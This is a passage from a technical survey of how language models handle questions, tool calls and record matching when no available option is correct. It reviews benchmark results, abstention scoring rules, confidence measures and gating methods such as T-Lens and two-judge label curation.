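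They tested ten models on school mathematics, graduate-level science and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. The questions were meant to have answers, so this again tests how models act when they don't know the answer. The models' abstention rates and stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, the models' decisions matched Chow's rule on 12% to 62% of questions.

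Wang and colleagues then took the decision away from the models and applied the rule to their stated confidence. The scores below are averages for penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, divided by one plus the penalty so that they are comparable:

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score, model decides | Score, rule decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
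| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | −0.853 | −0.169 |

GPT-5-mini clearly did not act on its own confidence estimates. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only when it is at least 91% confident, but GPT-5-mini kept answering with an average confidence of 67%. Enforcing such a threshold externally, instead of leaving the decision to the model, raised the scores of all ten models.

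Every score in the last column is still below zero, which is the score a program would get by always abstaining. The models' stated confidence is inaccurate on these questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's was off by 84 percentage points on average. When the penalty is 5 and the threshold is 83%, a model with a stated confidence of 91% follows the rule by answering, and its mistake is overconfidence. On the graduate science questions, GPT-5-mini's confidence was much closer to its accuracy. Averaged over all penalties, it scored 0.252 there by its own decisions and 0.320 with the rule.

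The prompt may partly explain why the model didn't abstain more often. After the scoring rule, it told the model to "Provide your best answer in your own words", which partly conflicts with the invitation to abstain. Tests by Góral and colleagues showed that a line like that can have a large effect. A second version added an instruction to use its confidence to decide, and to abstain if it wasn't confident enough. That changed very little either, though the line about the best answer was still there.

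Kalai and colleagues got a more encouraging result than RiskEval did. As they raised the threshold, their four models abstained more, with one exception, and simply stating a penalty of 1 raised all four scores. But the models still abstained far too little, and at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero without the safeguard. Any of the differences in models, questions and prompts could explain why the results differ from RiskEval's.

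### Paying for abstention

A penalty makes errors worse, but a scoring rule can also make abstention better. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried this with a prompt that offers 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". It also asks for the model's confidence and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. If abstaining earns r, choosing has to beat r instead of zero, and the threshold becomes

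p > (k + r) / (g + k)

With these payoffs, that value is 0.7. The main questions came from PopQA, which covers many little-known people and things. All of these questions have answers.

Zong and colleagues checked whether abstentions were justified by making the model give its best guess afterwards. A model that abstains well withholds many wrong answers and few right ones. When asked plainly, GPT-5-mini answered 97% of the questions, and 53% of its answers were wrong. With the full prompt, it answered 56% of the questions, and 36% of its answers were wrong.

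The most revealing test used extreme payoffs. In the table, the last two columns give the share of GPT-5-mini's wrong answers that it held back and the share of its right answers that it gave:

| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Choose if p is above | Wrong answers held back | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 48.1% | 90.0% |
| 100 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 40.0% | 94.2% |
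| 1 | −100 | 0.4 | 0.99 | 47.4% | 90.6% |
| 1 | −1 | 40 | never | 77.6% | 67.7% |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 had no effect, as in RiskEval. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 had a large effect. Abstaining was then worth 40 times as much as a right answer, so the model should always have abstained. But it still gave two thirds of its right answers, and the figures imply that it answered about 43% of the questions overall.

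So GPT-5-mini reacts to stated payoffs, but not by working out a threshold. Zong and colleagues also found that a penalty of 1 led to more abstention than no penalty. The model seems to respond to the fact that errors are penalized and abstaining has some value, and much less to the amounts. This might explain why Kim and Jung saw no change between penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2, since the prompt mentioned a penalty each time.

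Other parts of the prompt also affect how often the model answers. When Zong and colleagues stopped asking for the model's confidence, it answered only 25% of the questions and withheld many more right answers. Removing the five principles had a smaller effect in the other direction, raising the share of questions answered from 56% to 68% and the error rate from 36% to 42%.

Whether this prompt works better than an outside rule depends on the model. Zong and colleagues compared it with a rule that kept the same number of answers, choosing those with the highest stated confidence. They scored each method by the share of wrong answers it held back minus the share of right answers it held back, and report that the prompt improved this score by 28.7% on average. That average combines a loss of 8% for GPT-5-mini, a gain of 16% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and a gain of 78% for Llama 3 8B, a small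 model from 2024. The outside rule's better result on GPT-5-mini agrees with RiskEval.

### Changing development instead of the prompt

Kalai and colleagues could reply that these experiments don't test their proposal, which is to change the scores that developers work towards while building a model. Each experiment only adds a few words to the prompt of a finished model. If developers have spent years selecting models on tests without penalties, Kalai and colleagues would expect those models to overlook a penalty in the prompt. Wang and colleagues interpret their own results similarly, suggesting that current training methods or leaderboards don't produce models that respond to risk.

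The reply is fair, but it shows only that the results are compatible with the argument. Models might not respond to penalties for other reasons, such as never having learned to relate the scoring points in a prompt to their own confidence. A model whose developers had used penalised benchmarks throughout would provide better evidence, but none of these studies includes one.

Penalizing wrong answers in benchmarks could help even if models never learned to take the penalty into account, because it would change how models rank. If each error on SimpleQA lost a point, o4-mini would score about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5, even though o4-mini is more accurate. A company choosing between two such models would then have a reason to release the one that abstains.

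It is less clear whether training on penalties works. Terven and colleagues used penalties as the reward in reinforcement learning for Qwen3-14B and found no consistent gain. They got better results by leaving the model unchanged and training a separate component to judge its answers. On one set of trivia questions, this component let through 30.9% of answers, of which 14.5% were wrong. A filter based on the original model's confidence let through 20.2%, of which 23.0% were wrong. On a second set, the component did worse than always abstaining. The reinforcement learning used only 504 questions per run, so training with far more data and computing power might give a different result.

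## Tool calls when no tool fits the request

A model that can use software tools can always reply in ordinary text, so it does not need a "None of the above" option. It receives the user's request and a list of functions, each with a name, a short description and the inputs it takes. The model can then answer the user or write a call, which names a function and fills in its inputs. A separate program reads the call and runs the function.

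If no available function can serve the request, the request is a no-answer item and any call is a false selection. *T-Lens* (Malagnino, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the user wanted the area of a triangle and the only tool was a body-mass-index calculator. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, called the calculator and entered the triangle's height as a person's height.

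### The Berkeley irrelevance test

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao et al., 2025) has become the standard benchmark for tool calling. Its irrelevance test has 240 curated requests and 884 contributed by users, all paired with functions that cannot fulfill them. A model passes an item by replying without a call, so its score is one minus its false selection rate.

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, mostly study needless calls to suitable tools, but they also ran this test. Leading models passed 80.2% of the items on average and open models 62.5%, which gives false selection rates of 19.8% and 37.5%. Two studies from October and November 2026 have newer scores for small open models:

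| Model | Requests declined | False selection rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.5% | 8.5% | *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.0% | 21.0% | same |
| Mistral-7B | 46.0% | 54.0% | same |
| Qwen3-4B | 88.8% | 11.2% | Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do* |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.2% | 18.8% | same |
| Falcon3-3B | 34.6% | 65.4% | same |

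Mistral and Llama wrote correct calls at almost the same rate (54.5% and 55.5%), but Mistral made more than twice as many false selections. Qwen3-8B did better than the average that Zeng and colleagues report for leading models. Those models are far larger, so differences in prompts or scoring may explain part of the gap between the studies.

The scoring is also flawed because it counts any reply without a readable call as a correct refusal, even when the model tried to call a tool and failed. Phi-4-mini wrote its calls in formats that the scoring program could not read, so it scored 100% on irrelevance and 0% on every category that needed a call. When Kovalenko and Redchych rescored its replies with a more lenient program, its irrelevance score fell to 87.5%. An irrelevance score is therefore hard to interpret without the model's score on requests that do need a tool.

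The best recent evidence on stronger models comes from *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 17 models on two versions of each task in a simulated workplace. In one category, the second version changed the tools so that they could no longer do the job. Gemini 3.1 Pro handled both versions correctly in 96.7% of pairs, compared with 75.4% for GPT-5.5 and 38.0% for GPT-4o.

Some of those failures were on the version of the task that the tools could handle. On tasks that each model completed when it had the right tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained every time the tools were inadequate. GPT-5.5 abstained 77.8% of the time, though stopping without explaining why also counted as a failure. Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs, so the perfect scores do not prove that these models never make false selections.

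### When the details fit the input fields

Models call some unsuitable tools more readily than others. After Kovalenko and Redchych trained Qwen3-4B on examples of tool use, its irrelevance score fell from 88.8% to 75.0%. In the failures they sampled, the model called the tool closest in topic to the request, such as a mortgage calculator for a question about compound interest. Adding training examples where the necessary tool was missing did not help. Adding examples where a tool matched the topic but could not do the job raised the score to 89.6%.

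*Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more specific explanation, called structural alignment bias. The paper argues that models tend to call a tool whenever the details in the request fit its input fields, even if the tool does something else. For example, a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store, but the only tool checks sales of Nintendo Switch games. The tool's inputs are a game title and a region, and the request contains both.

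The SABEval dataset separates two questions: whether a request's details match a tool's input fields, and whether the tool does what the request asks. It uses 101 templates, each of which produces several tools with identical input fields but different purposes, such as one for PlayStation games and one for Switch games. GPT-4o wrote requests for each tool, and the researchers paired each request with a different tool from the same template. This gave 5,050 items in which every detail in the request had a matching field but the tool served the wrong purpose.

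The researchers tested five open models: three versions of Qwen3, with reasoning mode off, and two models trained to call tools. With randomly chosen tools, none made a call on more than 0.16% of items. On SABEval, call rates ranged from 10.5% to 41.9%. When the researchers added four more fields to each tool and matching details to the requests, the highest rate reached 90.4%. Each item offered only one tool, so the models could not have been choosing the least wrong of several options.

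The comparison with random tools exaggerates the effect of form, because SABEval's tools are also much closer to the requests in topic. A second experiment deals with this by changing one input field and leaving the tool's purpose alone. Qwen3-8B's rates of calling the useless tool were:

| Change to the tool | Example | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | game title, region | 53.4% |
| Add a field | game title, region, whether to include add-ons | 46.2% |
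| Remove a field | game title | 26.1% |
| Replace a field | game title, whether to include add-ons | 23.2% |

Replacing one field more than halved the call rate, so the fit of the fields clearly matters. Removing a field had a much larger effect than adding one, so a detail with no matching field seems to reduce calls more than an empty field does. Even after the replacement, Qwen called the tool on nearly a quarter of the items. This may be because the other fields still fitted and the topic was shared.

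Similar wording alone does not explain the bias. In another test, the researchers moved details from the input fields into the tool's description, so that a tool for sandals became a tool for men's sandals. This made the description more similar to the request but left fewer fields to fill. When they moved four details, Qwen3-8B's call rate fell from 83.1% to 57.1%.

Larger models did no better, and Qwen3-32B made more of these calls than Qwen3-8B. Reasoning lowered Qwen3-14B's rate from 50.8% to 29.2% on a small subset. All the models had 4 to 32 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the strongest models have the same bias.

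### Strengthening the check on purpose

Liu and colleagues also looked for the source of the bias inside the models. Language models contain attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another, and an attention weight controls how much passes between two positions. The researchers estimated how much each weight α contributed to the decision:

contribution ≈ α × ∂m/∂α

Here m measures how strongly the model favours a call over a refusal, and ∂m/∂α is how fast m changes with the weight α. For refusals, the sign of m is reversed.

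They then looked for the weights that check a tool's purpose by swapping the right tool into requests the model had refused, which made the model call it. They looked for the weights that match details to fields by replacing one field in mistaken calls, which made the model refuse. In each case, they kept the weights whose contribution differed most between the two versions.

The correction strengthens the first group of weights and weakens the second, without retraining the model. The researchers tested it on tools from templates that they had not used to find the weights. The table shows the percentage of useless tools called, and accuracy on ordinary tasks that need a single call:

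| Model | SABEval, before | After | With four extra fields, before | After | Ordinary tasks, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.6 | 8.3 | 89.8 | 36.0 | 65 | 63 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.4 | 4.3 | 82.4 | 11.1 | 71 | 67 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.4 | 5.6 | 91.0 | 21.2 | 68 | 68 |
| ToolACE-2.5-8B | 38.0 | 3.4 | 68.0 | 11.5 | 90 | 89 |
| Watt-Tool-8B | 8.7 | 2.5 | 39.5 | 12.7 | 84 | 83 |

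Across all versions of SABEval, the correction lowered the call rate by 45.6 points on average. Accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by at most four points, so the models had not simply stopped calling tools.

Adding "If none of the tools can be used, point it out" to the prompt lowered the rate by only 11.2 points. Giving Qwen3-8B a complete example of a correct refusal raised its rate on the basic dataset from 30.4% to 63.7%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the example, which included a full tool definition, strengthened the model's attention to form.

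### Checking a call before it runs

A gate like those for out-of-scope requests can also block suspicious tool calls. One common warning sign is high entropy, which means the model is unsure and spreads its probability over many possible next words. But a model can be confident that it should make a call and still be wrong about the tool. When Gemma called the body-mass calculator, its entropy was at the 89th percentile of calls on requests that did need a tool, so a cut-off that blocked only the top 5% would have let the call through.

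T-Lens adds a measure of whether the tool suits the request. Like SCOPE, it uses the numbers inside the model (its hidden state), in this case just before the model answers. An existing technique, the Jacobian lens, can turn a word into a direction in the space of these numbers. To get a direction for a tool that does not fit, Malagnino and colleagues took the direction for six words, including "irrelevant" and "unavailable", and subtracted the direction for their opposites.

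They then split this direction in two. One part overlaps with known directions for uncertainty. The other, which they call applicability, matches pairs of opposites such as "necessary" and "unnecessary" or "compatible" and "incompatible". They discarded what was left over. The score for a call is

s = z(u) + z(a) + z(e)

where u and a measure how far the hidden state lies along the uncertainty and applicability directions, e is the average entropy, and z puts all three on the same scale. T-Lens blocks the call if s is above a cut-off. Setting the cut-off requires examples of needed calls but no examples of inappropriate ones.

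The researchers compared methods on nine open models, with each method blocking 5% of needed calls. The table gives the percentage of inappropriate calls that each method stopped on the Berkeley benchmark and two others:

| Method | Berkeley | RelyToolBench | MetaTool |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Lens | 52.2 | 55.2 | 16.5 |
| T-Lens without applicability | 47.8 | 43.1 | 11.8 |
| Entropy | 34.9 | 15.0 | 6.9 |
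| Asking the model whether its call is right | 37.2 | 19.2 | 34.7 |

T-Lens stopped far more inappropriate calls than entropy did. It also stopped the call to the body-mass calculator, but only narrowly. On the Berkeley test, T-Lens kept most of its advantage without the applicability measure. Applicability mattered more on RelyToolBench, but that result depends heavily on Llama 3.1 8B because the other models rarely called a useless tool there. On MetaTool, where the model chooses among ten plugins, asking the model to check its own call worked twice as well as T-Lens but required an extra query.

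It is also unclear how specific the applicability measure is to tools. In all four models tested, it rose sharply when the right tool was swapped for an unsuitable one with the same input fields, but hardly changed when the right tool's description was reworded. This is good evidence that the measure responds to a tool's purpose. However, a version of the score built from unrelated opposites such as "happy" and "unhappy" stopped 53.8% of inappropriate calls on average, compared with 56.4% for T-Lens in the same test. T-Lens may be detecting something closer to a general signal that something is wrong.

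### The cost in needed calls

A lower false selection rate may only mean that the model has become more reluctant to call tools. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, separate a model's ability to tell when a call is appropriate from its willingness to make one. Let H be the share of requests needing a call on which the model makes one, and f the false selection rate. Then

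sensitivity = z(H) − z(f)

criterion = −½ × (z(H) + z(f))

In these formulas, z converts a share into a position on the normal bell curve, with 50% at zero. A higher criterion means the model is less likely to call a tool. Gemma-2-9B and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy (65% and 64%) on a benchmark that also includes requests with missing details. But Gemma rarely called a tool even when it should have, which lowers recall. Phi called one on most items, including many where it shouldn't have, which lowers precision.

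Changing the cut-off in T-Lens moves the criterion. T-Lens is also more sensitive than entropy, because it stops more inappropriate calls for the same loss of needed ones. Applying the formula to the average Berkeley results gives a sensitivity of about 1.7 for T-Lens and 1.3 for entropy.

Suppose a model makes 100 calls, 80 needed and 20 inappropriate. If precision measures only whether calls are appropriate, it starts at 80%. T-Lens would let through 76 needed calls and about 10 inappropriate ones, raising precision to 89%. Entropy would let through 76 and 13, raising it to 85%. Both methods would block 5% of the needed calls, reducing recall by the same proportion.

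If only one call in 100 were inappropriate, T-Lens would block nearly ten needed calls for each inappropriate one it stopped. That might be acceptable for a tool that transfers money, but probably not for one that checks the weather.

A cut-off can also block more needed calls than planned because, as with Jev's none-option, one that suits one set of requests may not suit another. When Malagnino and colleagues set the cut-off on curated Berkeley requests and applied it to requests from users, T-Lens stopped 72.3% of inappropriate calls but blocked 18.8% of needed ones, almost four times the target. Entropy blocked 15.5% of needed calls.

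## Record matching when no candidate matches

Payment companies receive records such as "EXMPL MKT 17" with the address "123 EXAMPLE ST" and try to match each one to a merchant in their database. A search step usually finds a short list of similar entries, and a language model picks the one for the same merchant, or none. A record is a no-answer item if the merchant is not on the short list, which is all the model is given. This happens when the merchant is not in the database or when the search step missed it.

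### Why a false match usually costs more

Huang, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges*, penalize false matches more heavily than missed ones. Their reason is that a false match assigns a payment to the wrong merchant and carries the error into that merchant's totals, while a missed match leaves a record unlinked, and someone can try to match it again later.

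One false match can also lead to others. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026) describes two restaurants called Sakura Sushi, one in Portland and one in Seattle. Another record contains only the name, so nothing in it conflicts with either restaurant, and a matching program may link it to both. Many systems assume that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C, so they merge the two restaurants into one. On a test set of 5 million records, merging records this way cut the F1 score from 0.667 to 0.002.

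When a language model sees the records already linked to an entry, one false match can make it more likely to accept another. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, using records of suppliers to French public bodies. They showed Qwen2.5-32B four records of one company and asked whether a record of a different company belonged with them. Qwen wrongly accepted it 30.8% of the time. When one of the four was a record of that other company, as it would be after an earlier false match, Qwen accepted the new record 55.1% of the time.

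In some settings, a missed match is worse than a false one, for example when a bank checks customers against a sanctions list. According to *Cost-Efficient RAG for Entity Matching with LLMs* (2026), models also tend to reject true matches when the records contain too little information.

### Scoring 2,000 merchant records

Huang and colleagues used 2,000 payment records that experts had already matched, each with 19 to 21 candidates. Of these records, 1,304 had at least one acceptable candidate and the other 696 had none. A model that always chose a candidate could therefore reach at most 65.2% precision, even if it was right on all 1,304 answerable records.

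The study sorts the results into four counts, leaving out correct rejections:

- correct matches (CM)
- wrong candidates (WC), where the model picked the wrong entry although a right one was listed
- spurious matches (SM), where the model picked an entry although none was right
- missed matches (MM), where the model picked nothing although a right entry was listed

The false match rate on no-match rows is SM divided by 696, which is the false selection rate under another name. Precision P is CM / (CM + WC + SM), and recall R is CM / (CM + WC + MM). The main score combines them:

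F0.5 = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

Written with the four counts, the same score is

F0.5 = 5CM / (5CM + 5WC + 4SM + MM)

A spurious match therefore counts four times as much as a missed match. Choosing the wrong candidate counts five times as much as a missed match, because it lowers both precision and recall.

This weighting also implies a threshold for choosing. Selecting a candidate with probability p of being right adds an average of 5p to the numerator of F0.5 and 4 to the denominator, so it raises the score only if p is above 0.8 × F0.5. For a system that scores 0.96, the threshold is about 0.77. Chow's rule gives the same threshold when the penalty for a wrong choice is a little over three times the reward for a right one.

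The study reports rates, from which these counts follow:

| Model | CM | WC | SM | MM | False match rate | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,250 | 10 | 18 | 44 | 2.6% | 97.4 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 1,206 | 11 | 15 | 87 | 2.2% | 96.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1,221 | 15 | 40 | 68 | 5.7% | 95.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, low effort | 1,191 | 12 | 39 | 101 | 5.6% | 94.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, in production | 1,182 | 8 | 42 | 114 | 6.0% | 94.8 |

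Gemma made 40 spurious matches and Muse made 15, but Gemma's F0.5 is only 1.5 points lower, partly because it missed fewer true matches. Claude has the best F0.5 even though it made three more spurious matches than Muse, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

A high false match rate lowers F0.5 much less when few records lack a match. A model that always chooses a candidate, and chooses correctly whenever the right one is listed, would score 70.1 on this test. If only 5% of the records had no match, it would score 96.0, about the same as Muse, though its false match rate would still be 100%. Huang and colleagues report the false match rate next to F0.5 for this reason.

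Raising the reasoning effort setting did not clearly help. It changed F0.5 by between −0.50 and +0.04 points across five comparisons, and the models took 1.8 to 5 times as long.

### A gate with two judges

Huang and colleagues want to use the models' answers as training data for smaller models. Merchant records can include people who run a business alone, so they prefer models that run on the company's own computers. They combined Muse and Gemma, two open models that fit on one workstation, as follows:

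1. Each model picks a candidate or replies that none matches. If it picks one, it also states how confident it is that the names match, and whether the street, postcode, city, state and country agree.
2. The gate turns the selection into "no match" if the model reports that the names differ, if its confidence is below a cut-off, or if any part of the address conflicts. Missing address details do not count as a conflict.
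3. If both models pick the same candidate with a confidence of at least 0.86, the record gets that candidate as its label.
4. If neither model has a selection that passes a cut-off of 0.80, the record gets the label "no match".
5. All other records go to a person for review.

The cut-off in step 4 must not be higher than the one in step 3. Otherwise, a record could get both labels, as 19 records did when the researchers swapped the two numbers.

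With the same cut-offs, the pair and three single models produced these labels:

| Labeller | Match labels | Correct | No-match labels | Correct | Left for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | 1,077 | 99.3% | 773 | 88.6% | 150 |
| Gemma | 1,175 | 97.2% | 725 | 90.5% | 100 |
| Muse and Gemma | 938 | 99.5% | 695 | 93.4% | 367 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,257 | 98.2% | 726 | 93.7% | 17 |

The pair made only five wrong match labels. The published counts imply that two were on records with no match, for a false match rate of 0.3%. But the pair correctly labelled only 933 of the 1,304 records that had a match, or 71.5%. If the records left for review count as abstentions, its F0.5 is 92.3, lower than that of any single model in the earlier table. Leaving more records for review to avoid wrong labels is reasonable for training data, where correct labels may matter more than labelling every record,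 but a poor choice for a system that has to match every payment. Claude alone was almost as accurate over all its labels (96.6%, compared with the pair's 96.9%) and left far fewer records for people to review, though it doesn't run locally.

The no-match labels were much less reliable, and raising the confidence cut-off makes them worse. Any choice below the cut-off is labelled "no match", even if the model has found no evidence that the merchant is missing. For example, a cut-off of 0.86 rejects a correct merchant chosen with a confidence of 0.83. Raising the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.86 added 64 no-match labels, and 40 of them were wrong.

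Even at 0.80, 46 of the no-match labels were wrong. Lowering the cut-off to zero would fix none of them, and in 43 cases both models had replied that nothing matched. Because the models agreed, none of these 46 records went to a person. Claude found the right merchant for 16 of them. Anyone using such a gate should check a sample of the labels it accepts as well as the disagreements.

The researchers chose the models, prompts and cut-offs using this same test set, which tends to inflate the results. When they chose the cut-offs on half the records and tested them on the other half, accuracy fell by only 0.14 points. They did not check the models and prompts this way, and they have not yet trained a smaller model on the labels.

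### Recall at a fixed precision

A single pair of cut-offs gives one point on a trade-off between precision and recall. A benchmark can instead fix the precision users need and measure a system's recall at that level. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Fill*, did this for spreadsheets. They blanked one cell in each of 2,200 tables and asked models to fill it in exactly. To measure recall at 90% precision, they ranked a model's answers by confidence and went down the ranking for as long as at least 90% of the answers so far were right. The score is the share of all blanks filled correctly by that point.

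The averages over 11 sets of tables, in percent, include:

| Model | Stated confidence | Token probabilities | Agreement among ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 21 | 41 | |
| GPT-4.1 | 27 | 47 | |
| GPT-5.2 | 51 | 54 | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36 | | 41 |
| o4-mini | 56 | | 43 |
| o3-pro | 56 | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38 | | |

Stated confidence is a number the model writes next to its answer. Token probabilities are the probabilities the model assigns to the words of the answer as it writes them.

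Gemini 3 Pro filled at least 94% of the blanks in three sets where other columns determined the missing value, such as a profit margin. It scored zero in six other sets, and Liu and colleagues attributed this to overconfidence.

A model can score zero even when most of its answers are right. The researchers treat all answers with the same confidence as one group, and models often give the same few confidence values. Suppose a model gives 100% confidence for 150 of 200 blanks. If 135 of those answers are right, precision is exactly 90% and the score is 67.5%. If 130 are right, precision is below 90% from the start and the score is zero. A few answers can therefore change the score greatly. On one set of public spreadsheets, GPT-5.2 scored 2% with stated confidence and 48% with token probabilities. On a set of company files, it scored 59% with stated confidence and 4% with token probabilities.

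The researchers' own system, also called Auto-Fill, scored 63% with three small Qwen models, at under 1% of the cost of o3-pro. They specialise in knowledge, reasoning and code, and each has its own measure of confidence. The code model's measure is the easiest to trust. The code model writes a formula for the whole column, and its confidence is the share of the known cells that the formula reproduces. The system converts the three measures to a common scale using 2,000 solved examples. It gives the answer with the highest confidence, or none if that confidence is too low.

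The same cut-off can also produce different error rates as a database grows. Han and colleagues held the new record fixed and varied the number of verified records shown for a company from one to sixteen. With one record, Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly accepted 0.5% of records from similarly named companies and had a recall of 11%. With sixteen, it wrongly accepted 24.5% and its recall was 71%. The six open models tested showed the same pattern, and most of the change came from accepting matches more readily rather than from telling companies apart more accurately. The effect disappeared on Czech and Bulgarian data, where a single record with a full address was enough to identify a company.

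Using labelled examples to set a single score cut-off helped. In a test where records arrived one at a time, five of the six models found 1.3 to 2.1 times as many true matches as when shown only a company's first record, with no detectable loss of precision. But a cut-off can't separate right answers from wrong ones when they all have nearly the same score. For companies with eight or more linked records, Qwen2.5-32B assigned a probability of at least 0.9999 to 83% of its wrong decisions.

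### Stated confidence against token probabilities

Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, compared ways of measuring confidence on five text classification tasks with 3 to 151 labels. They used two scores. AUROC is the chance that a right answer, picked at random, has a higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The averages for nine open models include:

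| Source of the confidence | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the label | 0.764 | 0.223 |
| Probability of "True" when asked if the answer is true | 0.741 | 0.227 |
| Stated percentage | 0.658 | 0.212 |
| Stated on a five-point scale | 0.636 | 0.150 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.569 | 0.254 |

Token probabilities are clearly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, while the five-point scale is better calibrated. Separation matters more when labelled examples are available, because they show which threshold gives the desired precision. Calculating the threshold from costs, as in Chow's rule, also requires calibrated confidence.

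### Detecting that the answer is missing

These results don't yet show that confidence can reveal when a list has no correct answer. Every blank cell in the spreadsheet test had a true value, and every list in the classification test included the right label. A model can be well calibrated when a correct option exists and still be confident when none does. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* reports an example from court cases. On cases with exactly one correct option, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3 percentage points for Jev and 1 point for two similar models. On cases with no correct option, where accuracy is zero by definition, the three models had a mean confidence of 83% to 87%.

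Part of this comes from scaling the probabilities to add up to one, which Cook and Song also do. The unscaled probabilities might be more useful for spotting a missing label, but Cook and Song did not test that.

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, tested missing answers directly. They took 500 medical exam questions and replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The results, in percent, include:

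| Model | Stated confidence, answer listed | Stated confidence, answer removed | False selections | False selections with confidence of 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 69.1 | 80.8 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 86.3 | 61.8 | 42.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 90.1 | 87.1 | 63.2 | 42.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 98.7 | 99.8 | 76.2 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 made the most false selections of the four models, but it was the only one whose confidence fell much when no candidate matched. An 80% confidence cut-off would have reduced its false selection rate from 80.8% to 18.6%, but would have barely changed Mistral's. The cut-off might also have blocked many of GPT-5's correct answers, since its average confidence was only about 81% when the answer was listed.

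The false selection rates may be too high because the replacement option was "Insufficient information" rather than "None of the above", which would have been true. The questions still contained all the information needed to answer them, so a model that could answer them could also rule out the replacement option.

Token probabilities were also high for the GPT-4o models after the correct answer was removed, averaging 88% for GPT-4o and 91% for GPT-4o mini. Mistral's averaged 66%, much lower than its stated confidence. But the study doesn't report token probabilities for the original questions, so we can't tell whether they fell. In the video tests of *When No Answer Is Correct*, token probabilities hardly fell.

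Record matching gives more encouraging results. In the test with French suppliers, each record from the wrong company was an item with one candidate and no correct answer. The open models' token probabilities separated these records from true matches with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.72 when one record was shown and 0.75 to 0.80 when sixteen were.

In the merchant test, raising the cut-off on Muse's stated confidence from 0.70 to 0.86 removed 18 of its 26 wrong selections, but also 137 of its 1,206 correct ones. Only 11 of the 26 were wrong candidates on answerable records, so at least seven of the 18 removed were spurious matches, made on records with no correct candidate.

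Both matching tests included examples with and without a true match, so users can see how a cut-off affects each kind. The examples used to set the cut-off in T-Lens show only how many needed calls it will block.

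## Questions with several, one or no correct options

A model that picks an option from a list with no right answer may select too readily, or it may have learned from exams and labelled datasets to treat about one option per list as correct. Both explanations predict false selections when no option is correct. When several are correct, a model that selects too readily should pick too many options, while one that treats about one as correct should pick too few.

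Suppose two models must select every mammal from two lists. List A has a bat, a whale, a dolphin, a shark and a penguin. List B has a shark, a penguin, a trout, a frog and an eagle, so it has no correct option.

| Model | Picks from list A | Picks from list B | Precision over both | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects one answer | bat | shark | 1/2 = 50% | 1/3 = 33% |
| Selects too readily | bat, whale, dolphin, shark | shark, penguin | 3/6 = 50% | 3/3 = 100% |

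The model that expects one answer behaves the same way on both lists, but it has low recall on list A and zero precision on list B. Both models have 50% precision over the two lists combined, so only recall on list A distinguishes them.

### Too few options

*SATA-BENCH* ("select all that apply") has 1,604 questions about reading passages, news, biotechnology events, toxic language, biomedical papers and EU laws. One question asks for the topics of a news item about a tender for soft wheat. The right answers are wheat and grain, and the wrong ones include barley and sugar. The questions have 3.55 correct options on average. Each has at least two, and the prompt includes this fact, so the benchmark has no questions without a correct option.

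The researchers tested 27 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI's o3 did best, but it selected exactly the right set on only 41.8% of questions. To measure what they call count bias, the researchers subtracted the number of correct options from the number selected. They report the average difference, the average size of the difference regardless of sign, and how often the count was exactly right. No model got the count right more than 48% of the time. Some of the results were:

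| Who answered | Exact match | Precision | Recall | Average difference | Average size of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.8% | 87.5% | 81.2% | −0.39 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.5% | 85.5% | 85.7% | −0.04 | 0.85 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 35.9% | 80.3% | 85.1% | +0.18 | 1.01 |
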